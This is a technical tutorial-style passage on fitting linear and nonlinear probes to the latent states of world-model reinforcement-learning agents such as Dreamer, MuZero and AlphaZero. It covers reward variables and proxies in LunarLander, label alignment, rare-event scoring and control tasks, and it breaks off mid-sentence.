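# Probing world-model latent states for the variables that determine environment reward

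## World-model agents, their reward heads, and what a probe can show

A probe is a small statistical model that a researcher fits to the internal activations of a larger, already trained neural network to find out what information they carry. The networks discussed here belong to reinforcement-learning agents that compress their observations into an internal vector and predict future reward from it. A researcher can probe this vector to test whether it contains the facts that determine reward, such as whether the agent is touching a coin. It is harder to establish whether the agent's reward prediction depends on those facts or on something that happened to accompany them during training.

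Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, define the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as the expected sum of the rewards to come:

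$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{j}\,r(S_{t+j},A_{t+j})\;\Big|\;S_t=s\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the environment's reward function and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less. Reward concerns a single step and depends only on the environment. Value adds up the discounted rewards that follow, so it also depends on the agent's policy and can change while the reward function stays the same.

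A world model is a learned network that predicts how the environment, or the quantities needed for planning in it, will change under actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes a "trajectory", a sequence of steps in the real environment, from a "rollout", a sequence the model generates internally, which is a useful distinction here. The latent state is the vector of activations in which the agent summarises its observations so far. The reward head is the output network that maps a latent state, and sometimes an action, to a predicted reward. The value head predicts total future reward or the final outcome of a game. Dreamer, MuZero and AlphaZero arrange these parts differently, so an experimenter has to know the arrangement before choosing which vector to probe.

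### Dreamer

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version of Dreamer, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. The parts of its world model that matter for reward are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f_\phi(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}) && \text{(recurrent memory)}\\
z_t &\sim q_\phi(z_t\mid h_t,x_t) && \text{(encoder, with the current observation)}\\
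\hat z_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat z_t\mid h_t) && \text{(dynamics predictor, without it)}\\
\hat r_t &\sim p_\phi(\hat r_t\mid h_t,z_t) && \text{(reward head)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The vector $h_t$ is a deterministic running memory of past states and actions $a$. The vector $z_t$ is a random sample that adds information from the current observation $x_t$. The latent state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$. The reward head takes both vectors as input, so a probe on $h_t$ alone could miss a variable that the head gets from $z_t$.

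The encoder computes $z_t$ from the current observation, which gives a posterior latent. When there is no observation, the dynamics predictor predicts $z_t$ from memory, which gives an imagined latent. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper on the second version, explains that prediction lets the agent learn behaviour from sequences of states without observing or generating images. The reward head is trained on posterior latents but afterwards used mostly on imagined ones. A training loss pulls the two distributions together, but Hafner and colleagues switch it off once the divergence between them falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits. An evenly balanced yes-or-no fact carries only one bit, so in principle a fact on which reward depends could be clear from the posterior latent but predictable no better than chance from the imagined one, without any penalty in training.

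What the latent state encodes depends on the other training losses. Besides predicting reward and whether the episode continues, Dreamer has to reconstruct its input from the latent state. When Hafner and colleagues blocked each learning signal in turn on a set of 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on this reconstruction. Successfully probing for a variable is therefore weak evidence that the variable is related to reward. The latent state will tend to encode a visible coin, for example, because the decoder has to draw it, whether or not the coin is related to reward. Small objects are the exception. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, argue that large backgrounds dominate a pixel-by-pixel loss, so the model uses its capacity for scenery and neglects small things that matter for the task. Their variant drops the decoder and keeps the reward head on the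 same pair $(h_t,z_t)$.

Dreamer consults predicted reward while it trains its policy. Starting from the latent states of stored experience, the world model and the policy network (the "actor") generate rollouts "in imagination", as the literature has it, up to a prediction horizon of 16. The training target at each step is

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big)$$

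where $r_t$ comes from the reward head, $c_t$ is the predicted flag for whether the episode continues, $v_t$ comes from the value head (the "critic"), and $\lambda$ sets the mix between the critic's estimate and the longer return. The actor learns to make this quantity large. The critic also learns from real rewards in stored experience, at a lower weight (0.3 against 1), so the reward head is not its only teacher.

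When a trained Dreamer agent acts, it samples each action directly from the actor, without lookahead or the reward head. Altering the reward head therefore doesn't change the agent's behavior until the actor is trained further. An unchanged policy doesn't show that the alteration was harmless or that the reward head didn't matter.

### MuZero

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, has a representation function $h_\theta$, a dynamics function $g_\theta$ and a prediction function $f_\theta$. (The letter $h$ now stands for a function and has nothing to do with Dreamer's memory vector.)

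$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,\,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad \mathbf p^k,\,v^k=f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function turns the observations $o$ into a first latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns the next latent state and an immediate reward. The prediction function takes a latent state and returns a policy $\mathbf p$ and a value $v$. The superscript counts steps inside the model from the present.

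Reward here belongs to a transition, and the network computes both $r^k$ and $s^k$ from $s^{k-1}$ and $a^k$. So the vector to probe is $s^{k-1}$, and the analysis must include the action, since a variable may affect reward only under some actions. For example, a key in front of a door matters if the agent picks it up. A probe on $s^k$ could well fail to find the fact that produced $r^k$, because the model need not retain that fact after the transition.

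The training loss, summed over $K=5$ steps in the published experiments, is

$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[l^r(u_{t+k},r^k_t)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k_t)+l^p(\pi_{t+k},\mathbf p^k_t)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

with $u$ the observed reward, $z$ the return that serves as the value target, $\pi$ the policy that search recommends, and a final term that keeps the weights small. There is no reconstruction term. Nor, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, is there any loss on the latent states themselves: after three imagined steps the latent state need not resemble the one that the representation function would produce from the real observations three steps later. (Theorists call a model that only has to get values right "value equivalent".) Finding a variable in MuZero's latent state therefore says a little more than finding it in Dreamer's, since no decoder put it there. Only a little, though. Information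 can pass through a network without serving any of its outputs.

MuZero consults predicted reward at play time, during search. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that repeatedly extends a tree of possible futures and keeps running averages of how well each branch turns out. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes one departure from older versions of the method, which play random moves to the end to score a new leaf of the tree; MuZero uses its value function. The rewards along the path to the leaf count as well. For a simulation that ends $l$ steps deep, the estimate $G$ starts as the value of the leaf. On the way back to the root, each step discounts it and adds the reward predicted for that step:

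$$G^l=v^l,\qquad G^k=r^{k+1}+\gamma\,G^{k+1}\quad\text{for } k<l$$

Changing the predicted reward on one branch changes $G^k$ immediately, without retraining, but the effect on the agent's move is less certain. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave their Atari agent 50 simulations per search, yet it still played well with only one, which amounts to following the policy network without planning. They suggest that the policy had by then absorbed the benefits of search. Predicted reward also shaped the policy during training, because the search supplied the policy's training targets, but editing the reward afterwards cannot undo that influence.

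Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero without a reward loss in Go, chess and shogi, where there is no reward before the end of the game. MuZero therefore has a trained reward head to probe in the Atari games but not in the board games.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, needs no learned dynamics, because a simulator applies the rules of the game. Strictly speaking it has no world model. It belongs in the comparison because it does have a latent state and an output that depends on it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train a single network on a single loss:

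$$f_\theta(s)=(\mathbf p,v),\qquad l=c\lVert\theta\rVert^2+(v-z)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$$

where $s$ is the board position itself, $a$ runs over the possible moves, and $z$ is the result of the game: $-1$ for a loss, $0$ for a draw, $+1$ for a win. As a reinforcement-learning problem, chess then has zero reward at every position before the last and a discount factor of 1, which is how *Diversifying AI* (2023) sets it out. Under those terms value and expected result are the same number, $v\approx\mathbb{E}[z\mid s]$. The rules score finished games, in training and inside the search alike. Nothing is left for a reward head to predict, and AlphaZero has none.

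The corresponding question about the value head is different, because winning a queen in chess earns no reward itself but makes a later reward more likely. A probe for material advantage tests for a variable that predicts the outcome of games between players of a certain strength. The standard for the value head is the expected result of such games, which nobody can determine from the rules alone. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probes the network's "torso", a stack of 20 layers that each output 16,384 activations. The value and policy heads both take the last layer's activations as input, and the search for each move uses both heads.

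### What a probe measures

The idea of the linear probe goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). In the form that McGrath and colleagues use, a probe for a numerical variable $c$ is a weighted sum of the activations in the latent state $s$, and a probe for a yes-or-no variable passes the same sum through the logistic function $\sigma$, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

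$$g(s)=\mathbf w^{\top}s+b\qquad\text{or}\qquad g(s)=\sigma(\mathbf w^{\top}s+b)$$

The researcher fits $\mathbf w$ and $b$ and leaves the agent's own weights untouched. The usual score for a numerical variable is the coefficient of determination, computed on examples that played no part in the fitting:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_m\big(c_m-g(s_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m\big(c_m-\bar c\big)^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of squared errors from always guessing the mean, $\bar c$. A perfect probe scores 1, one no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The denominator grows with the variable's spread, so errors of the same size give a higher $R^2$ when the variable varies widely than when it barely changes. Scores from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable. For yes-or-no variables, McGrath and colleagues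 instead report how far accuracy exceeds that of random labels.

$R^2$ measures how well a probe can recover $c$ from the latent state, not how much information about $c$ the state contains. As McGrath and colleagues explain, no layer of a network can hold more information about a position than the input did, but layers can change how easily a probe of limited capacity extracts it. An encrypted picture likewise contains as much information as the original but is harder to read. A variable is therefore decodable only relative to a stated class of probe. The score also has to beat stated baselines, including control tasks, which measure how well a probe can do by memorising random labels.

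The choice of probe class matters particularly for reward heads. Dreamer's reward head is a multi-layer network, and its training does not require the latent state to encode variables linearly. The head may therefore depend on a variable that a linear probe fails to find.

### Three claims that come apart

If the probe scores well, the variable can be decoded from the latent state, but the score does not support two further claims that people might be tempted to make.

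One claim is that the reward head uses the variable, meaning that changing the variable in the latent state, with all else fixed, changes the head's output. If $s$ and $s'$ differ only in the encoded value of $c$, then $\hat r(s)\neq\hat r(s')$. A probe does not involve the head, so its score cannot show whether the head uses the variable. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, which they describe as a correlation between human concepts and the representation, with no claim of causation.

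The other is that the head's output matches the environment's reward over some stated range of situations. One can check this by comparing predicted rewards with real ones, without examining the network's internals. However, a match does not show which variables the head used, and a head can use the right variable and still predict a reward of the wrong size.

A Dreamer-type agent might be trained on a game that rewards it for touching a coin, with the coin at the right-hand wall in every training level. Contact with the coin is the reward variable, the quantity in the environment's true state that reward depends on. Contact with the wall is a proxy variable, which correlates with reward in the training data but has no effect on it. The latent state could record the coin's position, because the decoder needs it, while the reward head depends on contact with the wall.

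A researcher now builds levels with the coin in the middle and fits a probe to the world model's latent states on those levels. The probe also locates the coin on further levels of the same kind, so the coin's position is decodable. But when the researcher edits only that position in the latent state, the predicted reward does not change, so the reward head does not use it. In the new levels, the head predicts a reward at the bare wall and none at the coin, so its predictions do not match the environment's reward. A policy trained on these predictions would run past the coin to the wall, a kind of failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.

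None of this would have been visible on the original levels, where the reward head's predictions would all have been correct. A probe for contact with the coin would have scored just as well on a latent state that recorded only contact with the wall, because the two contacts always happen together.

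## Choosing the reward variables and the states to test

Testing the agent in the coin game requires two labels for every state, one for contact with the coin and one for contact with the wall. In a simulated environment, the reward function is code, so a researcher can use its inputs as an initial list of quantities to label.

### A worked example: LunarLander

In LunarLander-v3, a game from the Gymnasium library of test environments, a small spacecraft has to touch down softly between two flags. At each step the agent fires the main engine, one of two side engines or nothing. It observes eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position relative to the landing pad, two velocities, the tilt angle, the angular velocity, and a contact flag for each leg. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, write the reward on an ordinary step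 as

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(o_t)-0.30\,\mathbb 1[a_t=\text{main}]-0.03\,\mathbb 1[a_t\in\{\text{left},\text{right}\}]\\
\phi(o) &= -100\big(\lVert p\rVert+\lVert v\rVert\big)-100\,|\theta|+10\,(\text{leg}_1+\text{leg}_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $p$ is the position, $v$ the velocity and $\theta$ the tilt, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function $\phi$, the shaping potential, is higher the closer, slower and more upright the lander is. The agent earns the change in $\phi$ minus the cost of fuel. Suppose an upright lander directly above the pad fires its main engine, and its height goes from 1.00 to 0.99 while its speed drops from 0.50 to 0.48. The potential rises from $-150$ to $-147$, so the reward is $3-0.30=2.70$.

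Angular velocity belongs on the list even though it isn't in the formula. Over a single step it nearly determines the change in tilt, so a reward head could use it instead of comparing two angles.

On the last step of an episode, the environment replaces this sum with $-100$ or $+100$. The agent gets $-100$ if the lander crashes or leaves the screen, and $+100$ if it comes to rest. Leaving the screen can be read from the horizontal position, but, as Smolyanskiy and Shock point out, the crash and rest conditions are internal flags of the physics simulator and are absent from the observation. The source code of the previous version, Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, has the same reward terms and contains the exact conditions. The crash flag switches on when the lander's body, rather than a leg, touches the ground at any speed. The observation also omits the height of the ground outside the pad,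 which is random. The $+100$ depends on whether the simulator has put the lander to sleep, its term for a body that has stopped moving. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, the reward applies "whether or not it is on the landing pad".

The same quantity can therefore be a reward variable for one term and a proxy for another. For example, distance from the pad enters the shaping term directly but doesn't affect the final $+100$. The proxies in this table are candidates, and a researcher would have to check how strongly each correlates with the reward variable in the agent's training data.

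| Reward term | Reward variables | In the observation? | Candidate proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Position, velocity, tilt and leg contacts at two successive steps | Yes, across two observations | Time since the episode began |
| Fuel | The action | No, but the model receives it | Slowing of the descent |
| $-100$, off screen | Horizontal position | Yes | Horizontal speed |
| $-100$, crash | Contact between body and ground | No | Speed and tilt near the ground |
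| $+100$, rest | The simulator's sleep flag | No | Being on the pad, both legs touching |

Smolyanskiy and Shock also measured how much of the reward the observations determine. They trained small neural networks to predict the reward of each step in 872 episodes flown by human pilots. The networks reached an $R^2$ of 0.29 from the current observation and action, and 0.97 when the next observation was added and terminal steps were removed. Both changes were made at once, so their effects can't be separated from these figures. The terminal steps probably matter a great deal. They make up less than half a percent of the 180,916 steps, but a single reward of 100 adds as much to a sum of squares as more than a thousand rewards of 3. On ordinary steps the reward is an exact function of the two observations and the action, so the remaining 0.03 presumably comes from imperfect fit rather than missing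 information.

For comparison, they used Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. Gymnasium's *Reacher* page gives the reward as minus the distance to the target, minus a small penalty for large actions, and the observation includes the vector from target to fingertip. The current observation and action alone predicted the reward with an $R^2$ of 0.9998. A researcher can therefore take practically all the probe targets for a Reacher agent from the current observation. For LunarLander, the researcher also needs the previous step and the hidden flags.

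### Why reward itself is a poor target

A probe for reward adds little because the reward head already predicts reward from the latent state. If the head is accurate, a network of its kind can decode reward. A reward probe also could not distinguish the coin from the wall in the original coin levels.

Different events can also produce the same reward. In LunarLander, a reward of $-100$ can mean a crash or a flight off the screen, and $+3$ can come from slowing down or from straightening up. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a multi-objective variant, returns the terminal reward, the shaping reward and the two fuel penalties as four separate numbers. These are useful intermediate labels for finding which part of the reward can't be predicted from a latent state, but they don't identify which event produced each value.

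Each proxy needs its own label because the latent state may encode both the proxy and the reward variable, and the reward head may use either. With both labels, the researcher can count how often the two labels disagree, fit a probe to each, and later edit one variable while holding the other fixed. The labels also have to be assigned without using the reward. If every step with a reward of $-100$ is marked as a crash, the crash label adds no information beyond the reward.

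Elapsed time is an easy proxy to overlook. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for learning representations of Atari games without reward. In Boxing, which shows a clock on screen, a linear probe on the representation learned by contrastive predictive coding recovered the clock with an F1 score of 0.79 out of 1, but the player's vertical position with a score of only 0.04. These networks had no reward head, but the clock would be much easier for a reward head to use than the boxers' positions if one were attached to such a representation.

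### Where the labels come from

The simplest source of labels is the simulator. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3 and two other world models on simple control tasks and stored the simulator's state with every rendered image. In CartPole, where the agent swings up a pole on a moving cart, the labels are the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and two velocities. Cosine and sine avoid the jump in the angle's value when the pole completes a full turn. In LunarLander, the crash and sleep flags are attributes of the running simulator, so a few lines of code can log them at every step.

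The standard Atari interface provides the console's memory, 128 bytes per step, but does not label the state variables in it. Anand and colleagues went through commented disassemblies of the games to find which byte stores which variable. They published 308 labels for 22 games, including the positions of players, balls and enemies and, in Breakout, whether each brick is present.

These labels include the score, but it is a bad target. Reward in an Atari game is normally the change in score, so the score is a running total of past rewards rather than a cause of the next one. The score is also shown on the screen, so a probe can recover it without a world model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used the same labels to probe two world models and included raw pixels as a baseline. In Breakout, a probe on the raw pixels recovered the score with an $R^2$ of 0.9998.

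McGrath and colleagues took many of their labels from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation function computes features such as material balance and king safety for any position. People designed these features to predict who will win, but the reward depends only on the result.

Recomputing the reward from the labels and comparing it with the logged reward is a useful check, whatever the source of the labels. A mismatch points to a missing variable, a wrong label or a shift in time.

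### Matching labels to time steps

It is easy to misalign labels and rewards by a time step because environments differ in which state they use to compute a step's reward. Before version 5, Gymnasium's Reacher computed the distance term from the state before the physics step, but since version 5 it has used the state after it. Labels aligned with the reward in one version are therefore one step off in the other.

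World models differ in which latent state a label belongs with. In Smolyanskiy and Shock's model, which follows Dreamer's design, the reward head is trained on posterior latents that already include the observation after the transition, so the label for a crash belongs with the latent state after the impact. In MuZero, labels belong with the latent state before the transition.

The shaping term depends on the change in the potential $\phi$ between successive steps, so the researcher should probe for that change as well as for $\phi$ itself. A probe that recovered $\phi$ with a typical error of 3 points would look excellent, because $\phi$ varies by well over 100 points during a descent. But the reward in the example above was only 2.70, and the probe's errors would obscure it unless they cancelled out between steps.

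### Choosing which vector to probe

Dreamer's memory $h_t$ receives observations only through earlier samples of $z$. If a crash happens at step $t$, $z_t$ can encode it, but $h_t$ can contain at most a prediction of it. The shaping reward also requires a comparison with the previous observation, which $h_t$ may preserve. It therefore makes sense to fit the same probe to $h_t$, to $z_t$ and to the pair.

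As part of their work on the "Reward Observability Fraction", a measure of the reward head's gradient, Smolyanskiy and Shock retrained their model with a reward head that received only $z$. They did this once on each of two graphics cards, alongside an ordinary model with the same random seed. On one card, planning with the restricted model gave an average return of 124 late in training, compared with 158 for the ordinary one. On the other card, both models deteriorated, and the restricted one ended higher, at 15 compared with $-32$. Smolyanskiy and Shock read the first result as consistent with the head getting part of the reward from history in $h$, but note that the experiment doesn't show what information the head takes from $h$. The evidence is also weak because there were only two pairs of models, and their results point in opposite directions.

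DreamerV3 draws $z$ at random from a set of categories, so a probe can use either the sampled value or the category probabilities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed the probabilities, which removes sampling noise and is a reasonable way to measure what the model has inferred. But the reward head receives the sample, so a test of what is available to the head on a given step should use the sample too.

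Results from posterior latents alone can overstate how well a model predicts reward from imagined latents, which Dreamer uses to train its policy. In Smolyanskiy and Shock's model, the true reward at a recorded crash was $-100$. The reward head predicted about $-80$ when the posterior latent included the crash, but only $-7$ to $-10$ when the model imagined the same event 25 steps ahead. A crash probe fitted and tested on posterior latents would not have revealed this gap.

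To label imagined latents, the researcher starts from a real posterior, feeds the model the recorded actions and attaches the labels from the recorded steps that followed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider rolled DreamerV3 forward this way 500 times from each starting point and averaged the latents to measure prediction accuracy. Individual rollouts are safer for studying a reward head. If half the rollouts end in a crash, their average falls halfway between the crash and non-crash latents, and the head may never have received such an input in training.

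The researcher can also probe the hidden layers of the reward head. Smolyanskiy and Shock's has two, each with 256 units. If the latent state encodes a variable but a probe of the same class can't decode it from the last hidden layer, the head has probably discarded it. Finding the variable there is weaker evidence that the head uses it, since a wide layer can retain information that doesn't affect the head's output.

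A negative result at one layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a variable. In DIAMOND, a world model that generates images by diffusion, Zhang's linear probes for the horizontal position of the Breakout ball scored below zero in early layers but 0.81 at the network's narrowest point.

### Collecting states in which proxy and reward variable disagree

A researcher needs states from the agent's own play to judge its ordinary reward predictions, because those are the states it is likely to encounter. But a skilled agent rarely crashes, so its play provides few crash states to test. Skilled play also tends to preserve the correlations that made the proxy a problem.

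Random actions are one way to cover more states. Anand and colleagues collected one data set with a random agent and another with a trained agent that took a random action with probability 0.2. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a random controller with occasional bursts of strong force, started it from a broad range of positions and recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task. Random actions still miss some states. In LunarLander, for example, they will hardly ever bring the lander to rest upright. Broad coverage also doesn't guarantee that a proxy and a reward variable will vary independently. For example, the coin in the training levels is always at the right-hand wall, however the agent moves.

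The researcher therefore has to construct states that cover every combination of the two. For the coin game, these are contact with both the coin and the wall, only the coin, only the wall, and neither. For LunarLander's $+100$, the important case is a lander at rest away from the pad.

In the version 2 code, only the ground between the flags is flat, so a lander at rest elsewhere will usually tilt. If the head then predicts less than $+100$, it might be because the lander is tilted and not because it is off the pad. Flattening the terrain in the simulator removes that ambiguity. Useful cases for testing the crash penalty are a gentle touch with the lander's body and a hard landing on the legs alone.

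Constructed states can be so unusual that the encoder fails on them. Before attributing a wrong prediction to the reward head, the researcher should fit a probe on some of the constructed episodes and test it on others. If the probe cannot recover the reward variable in the test episodes, the head may never have received that information.

### Splitting by episode and scoring rare rewards

Successive frames of an episode are almost identical. If frames are split at random between training and test sets, most test frames will have close neighbours in the training set, and the probe can score well by matching them to those neighbours. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by putting 80% of complete episodes in the training set and 20% in the test set. Anand and colleagues ensured that no frame appeared in both sets, which is weaker because near-duplicates can remain. Zhang reports five-fold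 cross-validation but does not say whether the folds keep episodes whole. Where an environment generates many levels, all episodes from one level belong in the same set.

Counting episodes also measures the sample size more accurately. Smolyanskiy and Shock held out 22,231 steps for validation, but these came from 122 episodes and so contain at most 122 terminal rewards.

With events this rare, accuracy is nearly useless. If a reward event occurs on 1% of steps, a constant predictor that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of events that the probe detects, are more informative:

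$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts correct alarms, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed events. If a probe raises 150 alarms over 10,000 steps with 100 events, and 80 of the alarms are correct, its accuracy is 99.1%, barely above the constant predictor's 99.0%. Its recall is 80%, its precision 53% and its $F_1$ score 0.64, while the constant predictor has a recall and an $F_1$ score of zero. If the probe outputs a probability, average precision summarises its performance over all alarm thresholds. A random ranking has an average precision of about 0.01 on this data.

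Researchers often add extra copies of rare events to the training data, which is harmless, but the test data should keep the natural rate. A probe with 99% precision on a test set with equal numbers of events and non-events would have lower precision at the natural rate, even with the same recall and false alarm rate.

The common practice of filtering out low-entropy variables can also remove variables that determine reward. Anand and colleagues dropped every variable with an entropy below 0.6 so that the rest varied enough to test a representation meaningfully. An event that occurs on 1% of steps has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so this rule would remove a flag for crashes that rare before probing.

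For numerical rewards, the researcher should report errors separately for terminal and ordinary steps. A single $R^2$ over all steps can be high because the probe detects a few crashes, even if it fails to predict the shaping reward on the other 99% of steps.

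## Fitting linear and nonlinear probes, with control tasks

Once a researcher has labelled the states and split the episodes, fitting a probe takes a few lines of code, but interpreting its score is harder. A probe can score well by memorising, or because the variable was just as easy to read from the raw image.

### The fitting procedure

The usual first step is to standardise each entry of the latent vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training episodes alone, so that no information about the test episodes leaks into the fit. Standardising matters because the probes below penalise large weights. An entry that varies between 0 and 0.01 needs a weight a hundred times larger than one that varies between 0 and 1 to have the same effect, so the penalty would almost exclude it.

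DreamerV3's $z$ consists of choices among unordered categories. Feeding the category numbers to a probe would treat category 7 as lying between 6 and 8, so the input should instead have one entry per category, holding the model's probability for that category. To test what the reward head receives, the entry should be 1 for the sampled category and 0 for the others. The entry for a category that the model rarely picks has a standard deviation near zero, and dividing by it can magnify noise. Dropping such entries could remove the one that encodes crashes, so leaving the probabilities unscaled is safer.

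A good first probe is ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights:

$$\min_{\mathbf w,b}\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(c_m-\mathbf w^{\top}s_m-b\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_2^2$$

Here $c_m$ is the label of state $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no variable, logistic loss replaces the squared error. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) fits ridge probes of this kind to the frozen states of a DreamerV3-style model. An L1-penalised probe replaces $\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_2^2$ with the sum of absolute weights, $\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_1$, which sets many weights to exactly zero. That makes the probe easier to inspect, but the state entries with nonzero weights are not necessarily the only ones that encode the variable. If several entries carry the same information, the penalty may keep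 one of them more or less arbitrarily.

The next step up is a small multilayer network. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, the layer widths and the stopping point on a set of validation episodes, then scores the chosen probe once on the test episodes. Tuning on the test episodes would favour settings that happened to suit those particular episodes.

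Probe scores vary with the data split and with the agent's training seed, and these two sources of variation need to be reported separately. Refitting the probe on different splits of the episodes shows how much the score for one trained agent depends on the data. Only retraining the agent from new random seeds shows whether training reliably produces the encoding. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four seeds of each model. Vakalis found that when a variable's encoding was barely strong enough for the probe to detect, the variable could be decodable in one run but not in another with the same architecture and data. If four agents scored 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.12, the mean of 0.64 would describe none of them, so it is better to report every seed's score.

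### What a gap between linear and nonlinear scores means

On real data, a multilayer probe sometimes does worse than a linear one, although with unlimited data it never should, since it can represent linear functions too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the two on networks trained on small symbolic tasks. On one model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.969 and the linear probe scored 0.961. On another, the probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525 and the linear probe scored 0.560. A lower score for the larger probe points to overfitting or poor optimisation.

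When the multilayer probe scores higher than the linear one, the latent state may encode the variable nonlinearly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed an extreme case by passing CartPole's true state through an invertible nonlinear transformation. Linear decoding became poor, while nonlinear decoding kept an $R^2$ of 1. The transformation lost no information, so the linear score alone would have been badly misleading. For this reason, Vakalis treats a variable that a linear probe misses as a "decode null", which is a weaker finding than showing that the variable is absent.

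The other possibility is that the probe computed the variable itself. In the coin game, the latent state might linearly encode the agent's position and the coin's position. Contact depends on whether the two positions coincide, which no weighted sum of them can express. A probe with a hidden layer can compare them and predict contact accurately, even if the world model never computed contact. If separate linear probes recover both positions but a linear probe for contact fails, the multilayer probe probably did the comparison.

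Under either explanation, the reward head could use contact, since Dreamer's reward head also has hidden layers, but neither explanation shows that it does. A probe with the same number and width of layers as the head is the natural choice for testing what information is available to the head. A linear probe tests the narrower hypothesis that the variable can be decoded linearly from the latent state.

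### Keeping the agent frozen

Some researchers let the network itself adapt to the probe's task, by attaching a new output layer and then training some or all of the original weights on the new labels. This is fine-tuning, and Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, show that it can destroy the information it is supposed to measure. They took a transformer with 109 million parameters that had learned to predict orbits, and tested several ways of reading the gravitational force from it. The scores come from 50 test sets with orbits outside the training range:

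| Readout | Correlation with true force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe, network frozen | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Multilayer probe, network frozen | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that the network had learned nothing about gravity. Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning weakened the encoding of speed and radius but not of mass. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, so more varied data might have done less damage.

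Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error. For a simulated supernova, which all the networks had predicted poorly, a linear probe on the best frozen network estimated the gas's internal energy with an error of about 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18%, because the network learned the answer from the new labels. But for a simulation of turbulent gas, full fine-tuning and the frozen linear probe gave nearly the same correlation, 0.81 and 0.83.

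Internò and colleagues also class multilayer probes as invasive. The table doesn't support that for multilayer probes on a frozen network, because those probes scored about as well as linear ones and cannot alter the network's weights. Multilayer probes may do too much of the computation themselves, but so can a linear probe with too much freedom. When Internò and colleagues fitted separate linear weights for every time step, the correlation rose to 0.96. They attribute the gain to the probe's flexibility, so a linear probe should use the same weights at every time step.

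Fine-tuning the encoder would also give the reward head latent states of a kind it never received in training, which is another reason to leave the encoder unchanged. The simplest safeguard is to compute the latent states once, save them and fit every probe to the saved copy. If the network uses batch normalisation, the researcher has to switch it to evaluation mode first, because in training mode its stored averages change even when its weights don't.

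### Control tasks

A probe can memorise even when the network is frozen. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much it can memorise. They fitted probes to ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, to predict the word's part of speech. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe can therefore score well by identifying the word from its vector and outputting its usual part of speech, without using any information ELMo encodes about the surrounding sentence.

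To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. They drew it from the same 45 tags, at the frequencies found in the real data, and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be a verb throughout and "quickly" a number. These labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

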